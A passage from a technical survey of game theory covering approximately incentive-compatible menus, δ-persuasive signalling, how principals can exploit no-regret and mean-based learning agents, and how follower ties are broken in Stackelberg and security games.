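When δ = 0.001, the seller gains 0.0005. For any distribution with bounded density, the gain is of order δ as long as the seller does not use lotteries.

### A discount that restores exact incentives

A general limit on the gain comes from an argument usually credited to the computer scientist Noam Nisan. Start from any δ-IC menu, reduce all payments by a fraction θ, and let the buyer choose freely. If a buyer with value v moves from the intended option to the one meant for v′, then

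- v x(v′) − (1 − θ)t(v′) ≥ v x(v) − (1 − θ)t(v), because v′ is now the better option
- v x(v) − t(v) ≥ v x(v′) − t(v′) − δ, because the old menu was δ-IC

Adding these inequalities gives t(v′) ≥ t(v) − δ/θ. The discount takes more off expensive options, so the buyer does not switch to a much cheaper one. The new menu is exactly incentive compatible and earns at least (1 − θ)(W − δ/θ), where W is the old menu's revenue. Since no exactly incentive-compatible menu earns more than U*, setting θ = √δ shows that W exceeds U* by at most a constant times √δ.

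The calculation is the same as for contracts because the seller's profit is the payment, so a discount of θ is a share θ of the profit. The sharper bound (√U* + √δ)² therefore holds here too. In the uniform case with δ = 0.001, it limits the gain to 0.033, about 65 times the gain from the two floors.

### What lotteries add

The true gain lies between these figures. Balseiro and colleagues show that it depends on how sharply revenue falls when the seller misses the best price p\*. Suppose that near p\*, a price of p loses revenue in proportion to |p − p\*|^α for some α > 1. Then the gain is of order

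δ^(α/(2α − 1))

The upper bound contains an additional factor of log(1/δ), which the authors suspect is unnecessary, and requires that revenue have no other local peak. The following values show the effect of α at δ = 0.001, ignoring constants:

| Shape of revenue near the best price | Exponent of δ | Size at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak (α close to 1) | 1 | 0.001 |
| α = 1.5 | 3/4 | 0.006 |
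| Smooth peak (α = 2) | 2/3 | 0.010 |
| α = 3 | 3/5 | 0.016 |
| Almost flat (α very large) | 1/2 | 0.032 |

For uniform values, revenue is 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so α = 2. A simplified version of their construction shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. With δ = 0.001, let the seller offer the following menu:

- A buyer with a value below 0.43 gets nothing and pays nothing.
- A buyer with a value v between 0.43 and 0.59 gets the item with probability 5y and pays 2.05y + 2.5y², where y = v − 0.39.
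- A buyer with a higher value gets the item for certain and pays 0.51.

A buyer with value 0.5 is meant to take a 55 per cent chance of getting the good for 0.256. Its best choice would be a 45 per cent chance for 0.205. The larger chance costs 0.051 more and is worth 0.05 more to the buyer, so the buyer loses only 0.001 by taking it. Most buyers with values between 0.43 and 0.59 make a mistake of this size. The seller's revenue is 0.2551, a gain of 0.0051, which is about ten times the gain without lotteries.

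In general, let the probability of sale rise evenly from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 2d around the best price, and let each buyer choose the option that would be optimal if their value were higher by μ. The buyer then loses μ²/(4d), while the seller's gain is proportional to μ. A wider interval permits larger mistakes for the same slack, but it also loses revenue of order d^α, because most prices in the interval are not the best one. With slack δ the seller needs d = μ²/(4δ), and the seller's gain balances the lost revenue when μ is of order δ^(α/(2α − 1)). If revenue is almost flat near the best price, spreading the sale over several prices loses almost no revenue, and the gain approaches order √δ, as in the example with adjustable effort.

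The mechanism of Balseiro and colleagues differs mainly for buyers with low values, giving even a buyer with value 0 a small chance of getting the item for free. They leave open the problem of finding the exactly optimal mechanism, as well as the case of several buyers. Their results imply that the optimal mechanism must use lotteries for any δ > 0, although a single posted price is optimal at δ = 0.

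These menus are less risky than the optimistic scheme in the persuasion example. If the buyer best responds exactly, the menu above earns 0.2466, which is 0.0034 less than a posted price of 1/2. The seller does better with the menu if it is at least 40 per cent sure of the favourable mistake, whereas the sender must be at least 98 per cent sure at a slack of 0.01. The two floors are safer still, because a perfectly rational buyer pays the lower floor of 0.4995 and the seller loses less than one part in a hundred thousand.

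### Why a continuum of types breaks the linear bound

If the buyer had one of finitely many possible values, the seller's problem would be an ordinary linear program with finitely many incentive constraints. Relaxing each constraint by δ would then raise revenue by at most δ times the sum of the constraints' shadow prices, where a constraint's shadow price is the rate at which revenue rises as that constraint is relaxed. With a continuum of values, there are infinitely many constraints, and this sum may be infinite.

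A buyer's option to pretend to have a slightly lower value limits what it pays. The payment for that lower value is limited in the same way, and so on down to buyers who get nothing. Relaxing the constraints lets the seller charge up to δ more at each step of this chain, and these increases add up. If each step lowers the value by μ, there are about 1/μ steps, so the relaxations can add about δ/μ to revenue. With K possible values, a chain has at most K steps and the gain is linear in δ, but the constant grows with K, so the bound becomes useless as the values move closer together.

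Balseiro and colleagues turn this picture into their upper bound. They keep only one constraint for each buyer, the one against imitating a particular lower value, and drop the rest. Dropping constraints can only raise the seller's revenue. If every buyer's constraint concerns a value lower by μ, linear programming duality limits revenue to

U* + Cδ/μ + 2μ

for some constant C. The best μ is of order √δ, which reproduces Nisan's limit. To get the sharper rate, they vary the distance and make it smallest at the best price. For α = 2 it is of order δ^(2/3) there and grows to order δ^(1/3) at the ends of the range. Short links matter only near the best price, and the longer links elsewhere keep the chain from having too many.

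They take the gap between their rate and √δ as a sign that Nisan's discount loses more revenue than necessary for many distributions. Designers often use this discount to turn approximately incentive-compatible auctions into exactly incentive-compatible ones, so a better conversion would be useful in practice.

### δ-persuasive signalling schemes

In persuasion, the counterpart of a δ-IC contract is a δ-persuasive signalling scheme, in which the sender recommends an action and the receiver never loses more than δ by following the recommendation. Maximising the sender's payoff over such schemes again gives the per-signal optimistic value. Some definitions multiply the loss by the probability of the recommendation before comparing it with δ. Under those definitions, the sender in the example with the Good and Bad states can get as high a payoff as under average slack.

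A sender who has to estimate the prior will often unintentionally choose a δ-persuasive scheme. Suppose the true prior is 0.3 and the sender's estimate is 0.305. Under the scheme that is optimal for the estimate, the sender says "yes" in the Bad state 43.9 per cent of the time. The true posterior after "yes" is 0.494, so buying lowers the receiver's expected payoff by about 0.012. The scheme is δ-persuasive for δ = 0.012, but a receiver who knows the true prior and makes no mistakes never buys.

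The sender has no money to pay the receiver, so it cannot restore exact incentives by sharing its profit. It can only change what the receiver learns, so the conversion depends on the inducibility gap. A small payment could get a rational receiver to take an action that is always slightly worse for it than another, but no information can.

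## Learning agents: the optimistic value as a ceiling on exploitation

So far the slack δ has been an assumption about the agent. Lin and Chen derive it from the way an agent learns. In their model a principal and an agent meet for T rounds, and the principal makes no commitment. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent's learning algorithm chooses a reply, which gives the probability of each action after each signal.
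2. The principal chooses its strategy for the round. It may know the algorithm and therefore the reply.
3. Chance draws a signal from the principal's strategy and an action from the agent's reply, and both players receive their payoffs.
4. The agent observes some feedback, such as the principal's decision or only its own payoff.

The principal can exploit what the agent has already learned. A buyer who has learned to trust the label "probably good" will buy the next apple that carries it, even if the seller has started putting it on every apple. But each bad apple worsens the label's record, and eventually the buyer stops buying.

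Without commitment, persuasion becomes cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty. In a single round of cheap talk, the sender in the example with the Good and Bad states earns 0, because it would say "yes" in both states and the receiver would ignore the message. Over many rounds, the sender's past accuracy can replace commitment.

### Regret and swap regret

Regret measures how much more the agent would have earned over all T rounds with the best fixed rule. A rule d assigns an action to each signal. If sᵗ, xᵗ and aᵗ are the signal, decision and action in round t, then

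regret = max over d of the expected value of Σₜ [ v(xᵗ, d(sᵗ)) − v(xᵗ, aᵗ) ]

For swap regret, the rule may also depend on the action that the agent took:

swap regret = max over d of the expected value of Σₜ [ v(xᵗ, d(sᵗ, aᵗ)) − v(xᵗ, aᵗ) ]

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the principal does, so its average regret per round goes to zero. A no-swap-regret algorithm has the same property for swap regret, which is a stronger requirement.

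Suppose the taxpayer from the tax game has played 100 rounds without signals:

| Taxpayer's action | Rounds | Audits in those rounds | Taxpayer's payoff | Payoff from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | 60 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| File honestly | 40 | 4 | 0 | 24 |

The taxpayer's total is −20. Always filing honestly would have earned 0, and always evading would have earned −20 + 24 = 4, so the regret is 24. Swapping the two actions would have earned 24, so the swap regret is 44.

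With two actions, a full swap combines the changes made by the two fixed rules, so swap regret is at most twice the regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) use this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* to show that a no-regret agent with two actions also has no swap regret. The argument fails with three actions because a swap can replace one action and keep the other two, and no fixed rule does that.

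A standard no-regret algorithm is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. It plays each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds its average regret over T rounds by 2√(ln k / T), for k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02.

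To get low swap regret, an agent can run one copy of a low-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for action a receives the payoffs from every round, multiplied by the probability with which the agent plays a in that round. If that copy has little regret, the agent would have gained little by replacing a with any other action. Lin and Chen extend both low-regret and low-swap-regret algorithms to signals by running a separate version for each signal. Regret is then of order √(|A||S|T) and swap regret of order |A|√(|S|T), even if the agent observes only the payoffs it receives.

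### What a fixed strategy secures

Suppose the principal plays the same strategy π in every round. For each signal, average the agent's action probabilities over the T rounds, and call the resulting reply ρ. Because π never changes, both players earn on average what π and ρ would earn them in a single round. Any fixed rule would have earned the agent what it earns against π. The average loss from ρ, compared with a best response, is therefore the agent's regret divided by T, and ρ lies in R(π, δ) with

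δ = regret / T

The agent is thus an average approximate best responder. The principal can get arbitrarily close to the average robust value at this δ by choosing π well. To do so, it needs to know both players' payoffs and a bound on the agent's regret, but not the agent's algorithm. In the example with the Good and Bad states, if the receiver's average regret is 0.01, a sender who always aims for a posterior of 0.574 is guaranteed at least 0.455 per round.

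Changing the strategy over time cannot improve this guarantee much. Lin and Chen prove that for every adaptive strategy there is an algorithm, with the same bound on regret, that limits the principal to the average robust value at δ/2. As long as the principal follows that strategy, the algorithm picks the response that is worst for the principal among those that lower the agent's payoff by at most δ/2 on average. If the principal deviates, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm whose total regret is at most δT/2, so the total regret never exceeds δT. In the example, no strategy guarantees the sender more than 0.495 against every receiver with an average regret of 0.01.

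The same construction works for swap regret, so a stronger learning rule does not by itself protect the principal. But this agent is contrived, since it has to know the principal's plan and choose its mistakes to do the most damage. Against a fixed strategy with a clear best reply, exponential weights makes most of its mistakes early, because the best action's lead keeps growing.

### What no strategy can exceed

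If the principal changes its strategy over time, low regret no longer means that the agent is approximately best responding. Low swap regret still does. Lin and Chen prove this by treating the signal and the agent's action together as one larger signal:

1. Sort the rounds into groups by signal s and action a. Let q(s, a) be the share of rounds in a group and y(s, a) the average decision in it.
2. By linearity, both players' average payoffs in a group are the same as if the principal had chosen y(s, a) every time. This is also true of what the agent would have earned there with any other action.
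3. Now imagine a single round in which the principal sends the pair (s, a) with probability q(s, a) and chooses y(s, a). This is a valid strategy. The average decision in each actual round met the constraint, and the constraint set is convex, so the average over all rounds meets it too.
4. Suppose the agent responds to the pair (s, a) by taking a. Any other reply to the pairs is a rule d(s, a) of the kind that defines swap regret, so the agent loses at most δ = (swap regret)/T on average by not using it.
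5. The principal's average payoff in the repeated game is therefore what it earns in this single round from an average approximate best response. That is at most the average optimistic value at δ.

The larger number of signals does not raise the ceiling, because one signal per action is enough under the optimistic objective. The argument applies however the principal makes its choices, even if it knows the agent's algorithm and sees the agent's reply before choosing. With an average swap regret of 0.01, the sender in the example can earn at most 0.61.

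The proof does not assume that the agent favours the principal. The agent pursues its own payoff, while the principal looks for a sequence of strategies that leads the agent into mistakes that benefit the principal. Each such mistake adds to the agent's swap regret. The optimistic value is an upper bound on what the principal can extract for a given amount of swap regret, not a prediction of what it will extract from a typical learner.

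A principal can earn nearly this much against some learners. If the agent in the earlier construction gives the most favourable reply for the principal instead of the most harmful one, a principal playing its optimistic strategy earns the optimistic value at δ/2.

Together with the √δ and δ/G rates for the distance from U*, the two results put the best average payoff that the principal can secure against a no-swap-regret agent between

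U* − order √(swap regret / T) and U* + order (swap regret / T)

If swap regret grows like √T, the lower end approaches U* like T^(−1/4) and the upper end like T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, they are about 0.03 and 0.001 away from U* after a million rounds. In the long run the principal earns U*, as if it had committed to a strategy and the agent had best responded. The sender in the repeated cheap-talk game gets close to 0.6, although it would get 0 in a single round.

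Hartline derives the same ceiling for Stackelberg games with a shorter proof, using what he calls the "optimistic Stackelberg value". For a follower action b and tolerance r, this is the most the leader can earn with a strategy that makes b at most r worse for the follower than its best action. For each b, the value is concave and piecewise linear in r, so in any given game it is at most U* + Cr for some constant C. Averaging this bound over the follower's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, shows that the leader earns at most U* + C × (swap regret)/T.

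This argument needs no inducibility gap, but C can be very large. Hartline gives this game, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The follower prefers Right whenever the leader plays Up with positive probability, so U* = 0. A follower who accepts a loss of r may still choose Left if the leader plays Up with probability r/ε. The leader then earns r/ε, so C = 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the leader can still earn 0.1 per round when the follower's average swap regret is 0.001. At the rate given above, and ignoring constants, the follower needs about four million rounds to reduce its average swap regret to 0.001.

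### Exploiting a mean-based learner

The principal can earn far more than the optimistic value when the agent is only guaranteed to have low regret. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability less than γ whenever that action's total past payoff, over rounds with the same signal, trails another action's by more than γT. The parameter γ goes to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

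Lin and Chen give a persuasion problem with two equally likely states, A and B, and three actions. Each cell shows the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

| State | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, √γ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The sender can gain only if the receiver plays R in state B. If the receiver believes the state is B with probability μ, R earns the sender 4μ − 2, which is positive only when μ is above 1/2. But at such beliefs M earns the receiver 2μ − 1, which is more than the 0 it gets from R, so a receiver that best responds does not play R. The other two actions never earn the sender more than 0. So U* = 0, and the sender can get this by revealing nothing.

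The same comparison gives the optimistic value. Whenever R earns the sender 4μ − 2 > 0, the receiver loses at least 2μ − 1, which is half as much. With an average loss of at most δ, the sender therefore earns at most 2δ. For δ up to 1/2 it can reach this limit with two signals. One has probability 1 − δ and a posterior of 1/(2(1 − δ)), and the receiver plays R after it. The other reveals state A, and the receiver plays L. So

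average optimistic value = 2δ

which is 2γ at a slack of γ. Lin and Chen state that this value is of order γ and cite their general bound. But L is never better than R by more than √γ, so the inducibility gap G is at most √γ. The general bound therefore gives only order √γ, and it takes the direct calculation to get 2γ.

A sender facing a mean-based receiver can earn far more by changing the meaning of a signal at half time:

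- In the first half, it sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B.
- In the second half, it sends signal 1 in state B and a new signal 3 in state A.

In the first half the receiver learns to play L after signal 1 and M after signal 2, and the sender earns about 0. The table shows the total payoff that each action would have earned the receiver in the rounds with signal 1:

| Time | L | M | R |
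|---|---|---|---|
| Half time | √γ × T/4 | −T/4 | 0 |
| When L loses its lead | 0 | −(1 − √γ) × T/4 | 0 |
| End | −(1 − √γ) × T/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second half, signal 1 always means state B, so M is the receiver's best action. But M starts far behind because of the first half. L soon loses its small lead, and R is then ahead until M catches up at the very end. The receiver therefore plays R after signal 1 in about (1 − √γ) × T/4 rounds, each of which gives the sender a payoff of 2. After signal 3 the receiver learns to play L, which does not reduce the sender's payoff.

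The sender's average payoff is thus 1/2 minus a loss of order √γ, part of which occurs while the receiver is still learning. With γ = 0.0001, the sender earns at least 0.45 per round, whereas the optimistic value at δ = γ is 0.0002.

In Lin and Chen's version, the sender reuses signal 2 for state A in the second half. Here the sender uses a new signal instead, because with these payoffs the receiver would keep playing M after signal 2, and the sender would lose 2 each time, cancelling the gain.

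The receiver has almost no regret. Its total payoff after signal 1 is about 0, and no fixed action would have earned more. But its swap regret is about T/4, because playing M instead of R would have earned it 1 in each of those rounds. At a slack of 1/4, the optimistic value is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is almost exactly what the sender gets. The ceiling therefore still applies if δ is set to the receiver's average swap regret instead of γ.

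Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner avoids this trap because it judges each action only on the rounds in which it played that action. Once it starts playing R after signal 1, M is better in every round in which it plays R, and the deficit from the first half no longer counts.

### Stackelberg games, private information and contracts

The half-time switch comes from Deng and colleagues, whose Stackelberg game has the same payoffs for the learner. In their game, the leader chooses the row instead of leaving it to chance. It plays the first row for half the game and the second for the rest, earning close to 1 per round even though U* = 0.

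Deng and colleagues also proved, without giving rates, that a leader can get arbitrarily close to U* against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated action. They showed that the leader cannot do noticeably better than U* in the long run if the learner has no swap regret, if the learner has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always have the same sum.

Deng and colleagues described the best way to exploit a mean-based learner as a control problem. The total past payoffs of the learner's actions determine what it will do next, so the leader steers these totals through regions in which different actions have the highest total. They left open how to solve this problem.

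*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in games without private information, the no-swap-regret algorithms are exactly those that protect a learner from an adaptive leader. If the learner has private information, the leader can earn more than the optimistic value even against a no-swap-regret algorithm.

A small example shows why. The principal chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns 1 if the agent accepts. The agent has one of two types, each equally likely in every round. Accepting earns the first type 1 − 2x and the second type 4x − 3, while refusing earns either type 0. The first type therefore accepts only if x is at most 1/2, and the second only if x is at least 3/4. No x makes both types accept, so the principal's best commitment earns 1/2, with or without signals.

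Now suppose the principal chooses x = 0 in the first half of the game and x = 1 in the second. The first type always accepts, and the second type accepts only in the second half. The first type faces an average x of 1/2 and would have done no better by refusing. The second type best responds in every round. Neither has any swap regret, but the principal earns 3/4. The proof of the ceiling fails because the first type responds to the average of the two halves while the second responds to each half separately, so no single strategy represents what both types face.

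Mansour and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, which applies to whole plans that say what each type does. In the example, the agent's plan in the second half is for both types to accept. Switching to a plan in which the first type refuses would have gained the agent 1 in each round in which that type occurs, so the new measure counts this as regret. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, state that the ceiling holds again in every repeated game of this kind if the learner has no polytope swap regret.

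Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, turned to contracts. Against a mean-based agent, the principal can gain from a "free-fall" contract, which pays well at first and then nothing. Suppose a success is worth 1 to a firm, and its worker has three options:

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.1 |
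| High | 1 | 0.4 |

A bonus of 0.2 induces medium effort and a bonus of 0.6 induces high effort, and the firm earns U* = 0.4 with either. Suppose the firm instead pays a bonus just above 0.6 for the first third of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The worker first learns to make a high effort, which earns the firm about 0.4 per round. Once the payments stop, the average bonus over all past rounds falls, reaching 0.2 only at the end. Until then, medium effort has the highest average payoff for the worker over past rounds, so the worker chooses it and the firm gets 0.5 per round without paying. Over all rounds, the firm earns about 0.467 on average. The worker's average swap regret, which comes from its unpaid effort, is about 0.067, the same as the firm's gain over U*.

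Free-fall contracts are optimal against such learners if the firm can use only linear contracts, but not in general. Guruganesh and colleagues give a problem with four actions in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round and another contract that changes over time earns at least 0.764.

### Which learning rules resist manipulation

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a condition, no profile swap regret, that is necessary and sufficient in a broad class of two-player games, including those with private information and those with several moves. Profile swap regret depends only on a summary of how often the players' choices coincided over the whole game. The summary can be split in several ways into parts in which the learner faces a fixed strategy, and the measure uses the split that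 gives the learner the least regret.

Computing the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues construct efficient algorithms that keep this regret to order √T. Over T rounds, an opponent facing these algorithms gains at most order √(dT) beyond the Stackelberg value, where d is the dimension of the game. They were the first efficient algorithms known to give such a guarantee.

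With several learners, neither the floor nor the ceiling carries over directly. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the principal earns less than the Stackelberg value. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the principal may gain by changing its strategy over time even if every learner has no swap regret. Learners who randomise independently in each round can still become correlated over time, for example if they all switch actions in the same rounds.

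Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that together prevent this manipulation and give each learner no swap regret. In every round, the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium, in which each one best responds to the others. This computation is hard to avoid, because any efficient no-regret algorithms that prevented manipulation in all games could also be used to compute Nash equilibria efficiently.

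The best way to exploit a manipulable learner may be hard to find. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds a near-optimal strategy against exponential weights in every game. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) also gives a hardness result for maximising the principal's payoff over the whole course of play against a given learner. This hardness gives a learner limited protection, since the principal can already earn much more than U* with a simple plan such as the half-time switch.

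Lin and Chen assume that the principal knows the agent's payoffs, and the floor is also harder to reach when it does not. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a principal who has to discover the payoffs during play cannot always lead a no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. The agent's learning rule affects how long it takes to find the Stackelberg strategy. In one family of games from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponential against a mean-based one.

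A learner can also mislead such a principal on purpose. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) constructs a no-swap-regret agent that acts as if it had different payoffs. The agent replies suboptimally whenever the principal tries its Stackelberg strategy, until the principal abandons that strategy. Each suboptimal reply adds to the agent's swap regret, so it could not keep replying this way to a principal that knew the agent's true payoffs and kept playing the strategy.

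## Why favourable ties are assumed and favourable mistakes are not

Most research on Stackelberg games assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. When the agent is only nearly indifferent, researchers usually assume it does what is worst for the principal. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) makes both assumptions. It first defines a problem in which the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, and then a version that protects the principal against every reply within δ of the agent's best. Lin and Chen remark that the favourable case for near-optimal replies is "usually not studied in the literature".

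### Strong and weak, optimistic and pessimistic

*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* describes Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, in which two firms make the same good and the larger firm (the leader) chooses its quantity first. The model has no ties, because the smaller firm (the follower) then has exactly one most profitable quantity. If the price net of costs is 1 minus total output, the leader produces 1/2, the follower produces 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8.

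Slack separates the robust and optimistic values even without ties. A follower that misses its best quantity by d loses only d², so with slack δ it can produce up to √δ too much or too little. The robust value is then (1 − 2√δ)²/8 and the optimistic value is (1 + 2√δ)²/8. With δ = 0.0001 they are 0.120 and 0.130, compared with U* = 0.125.

In games with finitely many actions, optimal commitments often create ties, so the model must specify how the follower breaks them. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one it breaks them against the leader. Researchers in bilevel optimisation, the study of nested optimisation problems, call these cases optimistic and pessimistic. They use "optimistic" only for exact ties, so the optimistic bilevel value is U*, not the optimistic value at a positive δ.

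One reason to prefer the strong version is that a weak equilibrium may not exist. In an example from *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, the leader chooses a number x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower then chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower picks 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x = 0. In the optimistic version, the follower breaks this tie in the leader's favour, so the leader chooses x = 0 and its objective is 0. If the follower instead breaks the tie against the leader, the objective at x = 0 is 1. The leader then does better with a slightly negative x, which can bring the objective as close to 0 as the leader likes but never to 0, so no choice of x is optimal and there is no weak equilibrium.

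Researchers also assume favourable ties for convenience. According to *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (2017), most studies handle the optimistic version because it is more tractable. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that under suitable convexity conditions the optimistic version reduces to a single optimisation problem. The pessimistic version becomes a three-level problem, because one must also find which of the follower's best replies is worst for the leader.

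### Why a favourable tie usually costs nothing

Assuming favourable ties for convenience is reasonable because the assumption makes little difference to the answer in almost all games. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in generic games, meaning all but a negligible set. The published version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), also analyses the exceptional games.

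The usual argument for assuming favourable ties is that the leader can break a tie itself by mixing in a little of a strategy at which the action it wants is strictly best for the follower. Any positive weight on that strategy is enough, so the leader can make the loss as small as it likes. The assumption is therefore shorthand for playing such a mixture. In the tax game, raising the audit rate from 0.25 to 0.2501 makes honesty strictly better for the taxpayer and lowers the office's payoff by 0.00004.

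### What changes when the slack is positive

With slack δ, the same mixing has to give the wanted action a lead of more than δ. This can require a weight of order δ/G, as in the proof of the robust bound, so the principal's loss no longer vanishes.

A principal that relies on a favourable mistake is even further from safety, because the action it wants may be worse for the agent than the best one by δ. To be safe, it must first make up this deficit and then give the action a lead of more than δ. The optimistic tax office would have to raise its audit rate from 0.225 to just above 0.275, which lowers its payoff from 0.91 to 0.89. Its surplus over U* is gone as soon as honesty becomes a best response. This holds in general, since no strategy earns more than U* from an exact best response. No nearby strategy secures the optimistic surplus, and a principal that keeps the optimistic strategy can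 lose far more than δ if the mistake does not happen. In the persuasion example, its payoff falls to 0.

Even at the best robust strategy, the follower's choice among near-optimal replies can affect the leader. Gan and colleagues prove that for any c below δ, there are games with three leader actions and an inducibility gap above δ where the leader's payoffs from the best and worst of these replies differ by at least c. They also found that an earlier algorithm for robust strategies, by Pita and colleagues, mixes the two conventions. Its follower picks the worst reply for the leader among those less than δ from optimal, but breaks ties in the leader's favour when a reply is exactly δ from optimal.

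### Ties that the principal cannot steer

The argument for favourable ties needs some strategy that makes the wanted action strictly best. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that there may be none if a defender has to protect targets in fixed groups. In one of their examples, a single patrol either follows a route past targets 1, 2 and 3 or guards target 4. If it takes the route with probability p, the expected payoffs from an attack are:

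| Target attacked | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2p | 2p − 1 |
| 2 | 2 − 4p | 100p |
| 3 | 3 − 6p | 4p − 2 |
| 4 | 12p − 8 | 30 − 33p |

At p = 1/2 the attacker gets 0 from each of the first three targets and less from the fourth. The strong equilibrium assumes that it attacks target 2, which earns the defender 50. But if p is any lower, the attacker prefers target 3, and if p is any higher, it prefers target 1 or target 4. The attacker's payoff from target 2 is always the average of its payoffs from targets 1 and 3, so no strategy makes target 2 strictly best, and the inducibility gap is 0.

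At p = 1/2 the defender may therefore get 0. It does best to set p just above 9/14, where the attacker strictly prefers target 4 and the defender earns almost 8.8. In this game the assumption about ties matters much more than any assumption about small mistakes. Assuming favourable ties raises the defender's value from 8.8 to 50, and also assuming a favourable slack of 0.01 would raise it only to 50.5.

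If the patrol could skip target 2, it could make that target strictly more attractive. Guo and colleagues prove that when patrols may skip any targets on their route, the defender can secure its strong equilibrium payoff as long as the attacked target has some protection. Some patrols cannot skip targets, such as air marshals assigned to a series of connecting flights. The scheduling systems for Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals use strong equilibrium, and Guo and colleagues warn that inflated estimates could lead an agency to acquire too few patrols or the wrong kind.

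They also measured how often the problem occurs in random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols. Across ten settings, the payoff predicted by the strong equilibrium was higher than its strategy could guarantee in 18 to 38 per cent of games. In 4 to 14 per cent of games, a different strategy guaranteed a higher payoff.

These frequencies depend on all payoffs being whole numbers between −5 and 5. If the attacker's payoffs from a target rise by the same amount whether or not the target is protected, the best margin by which the defender can make that target attractive also rises by that amount. So with continuously distributed payoffs, a best margin of exactly 0 would almost never occur, consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result for generic games.

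Although exact ties are almost always harmless, near-ties can still hurt the defender, because a tiny margin is little help against an attacker that makes mistakes. Suppose target 2 in the example gives the attacker 0.01 more than before. At p = 1/2 it is now the attacker's unique best choice, and the defender earns 50 from a perfectly rational attacker. But an attacker with a slack of 0.02 may still choose target 1 or 3, and the most the defender can guarantee against it is about 8.7.

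### Several followers

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, consider it reasonable to assume that a single follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because all its best replies give it the same payoff. They reject the assumption when several followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, because different equilibria can give the followers different payoffs.

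Suppose two followers each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. "Both A" and "both B" are equilibria, and the standard formulation lets the leader count on "both B", even though each follower gets 1 less there than in "both A". The leader also cannot rule out "both A" by slightly changing its strategy, because a follower that switches to B alone loses 2.

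Li and colleagues therefore study a leader that plans for the worst equilibrium. They include approximate equilibria, in which no follower can gain more than ε by deviating, and then let ε go to 0. They do this partly because the set of exact equilibria may be empty and can change abruptly when the leader's strategy is slightly off. The leader's value in this limit can be lower than its worst case over exact equilibria, so even an arbitrarily small ε can hurt the leader.

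Optimism also loses its computational advantage when there are several followers. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* recounts that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either the optimistic or the pessimistic equilibrium to within even a polynomial factor when two followers play a Nash equilibrium.

### Mistakes with an unknown cause or a purpose

Gan and colleagues plan for the worst near-optimal reply partly because this requires no theory of why the follower errs. The leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs, the follower may have misperceived the leader's strategy or failed to find its best action, or several of these may be true at once.

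A principal who doesn't know why the agent makes mistakes can hardly be confident that they will help, even though this ignorance doesn't make harmful mistakes more likely than helpful ones. The lack of confidence matters most when relying on a helpful mistake requires near certainty, as in the persuasion example. The argument is weaker when less is at stake, as for the seller with a menu of lotteries.

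Some agents have a reason to choose a suboptimal action. Suppose a seller lowers its price after every refusal. A buyer who values the good at 0.60 may refuse a price of 0.59, giving up 0.01 now in the hope of a larger discount later. The seller loses a sale and underestimates what the buyer would pay.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, limit such behaviour by delaying the principal's reaction. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, and the principal reacts to an action only after D rounds. All the later payoffs that today's action can influence are then worth at most

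γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

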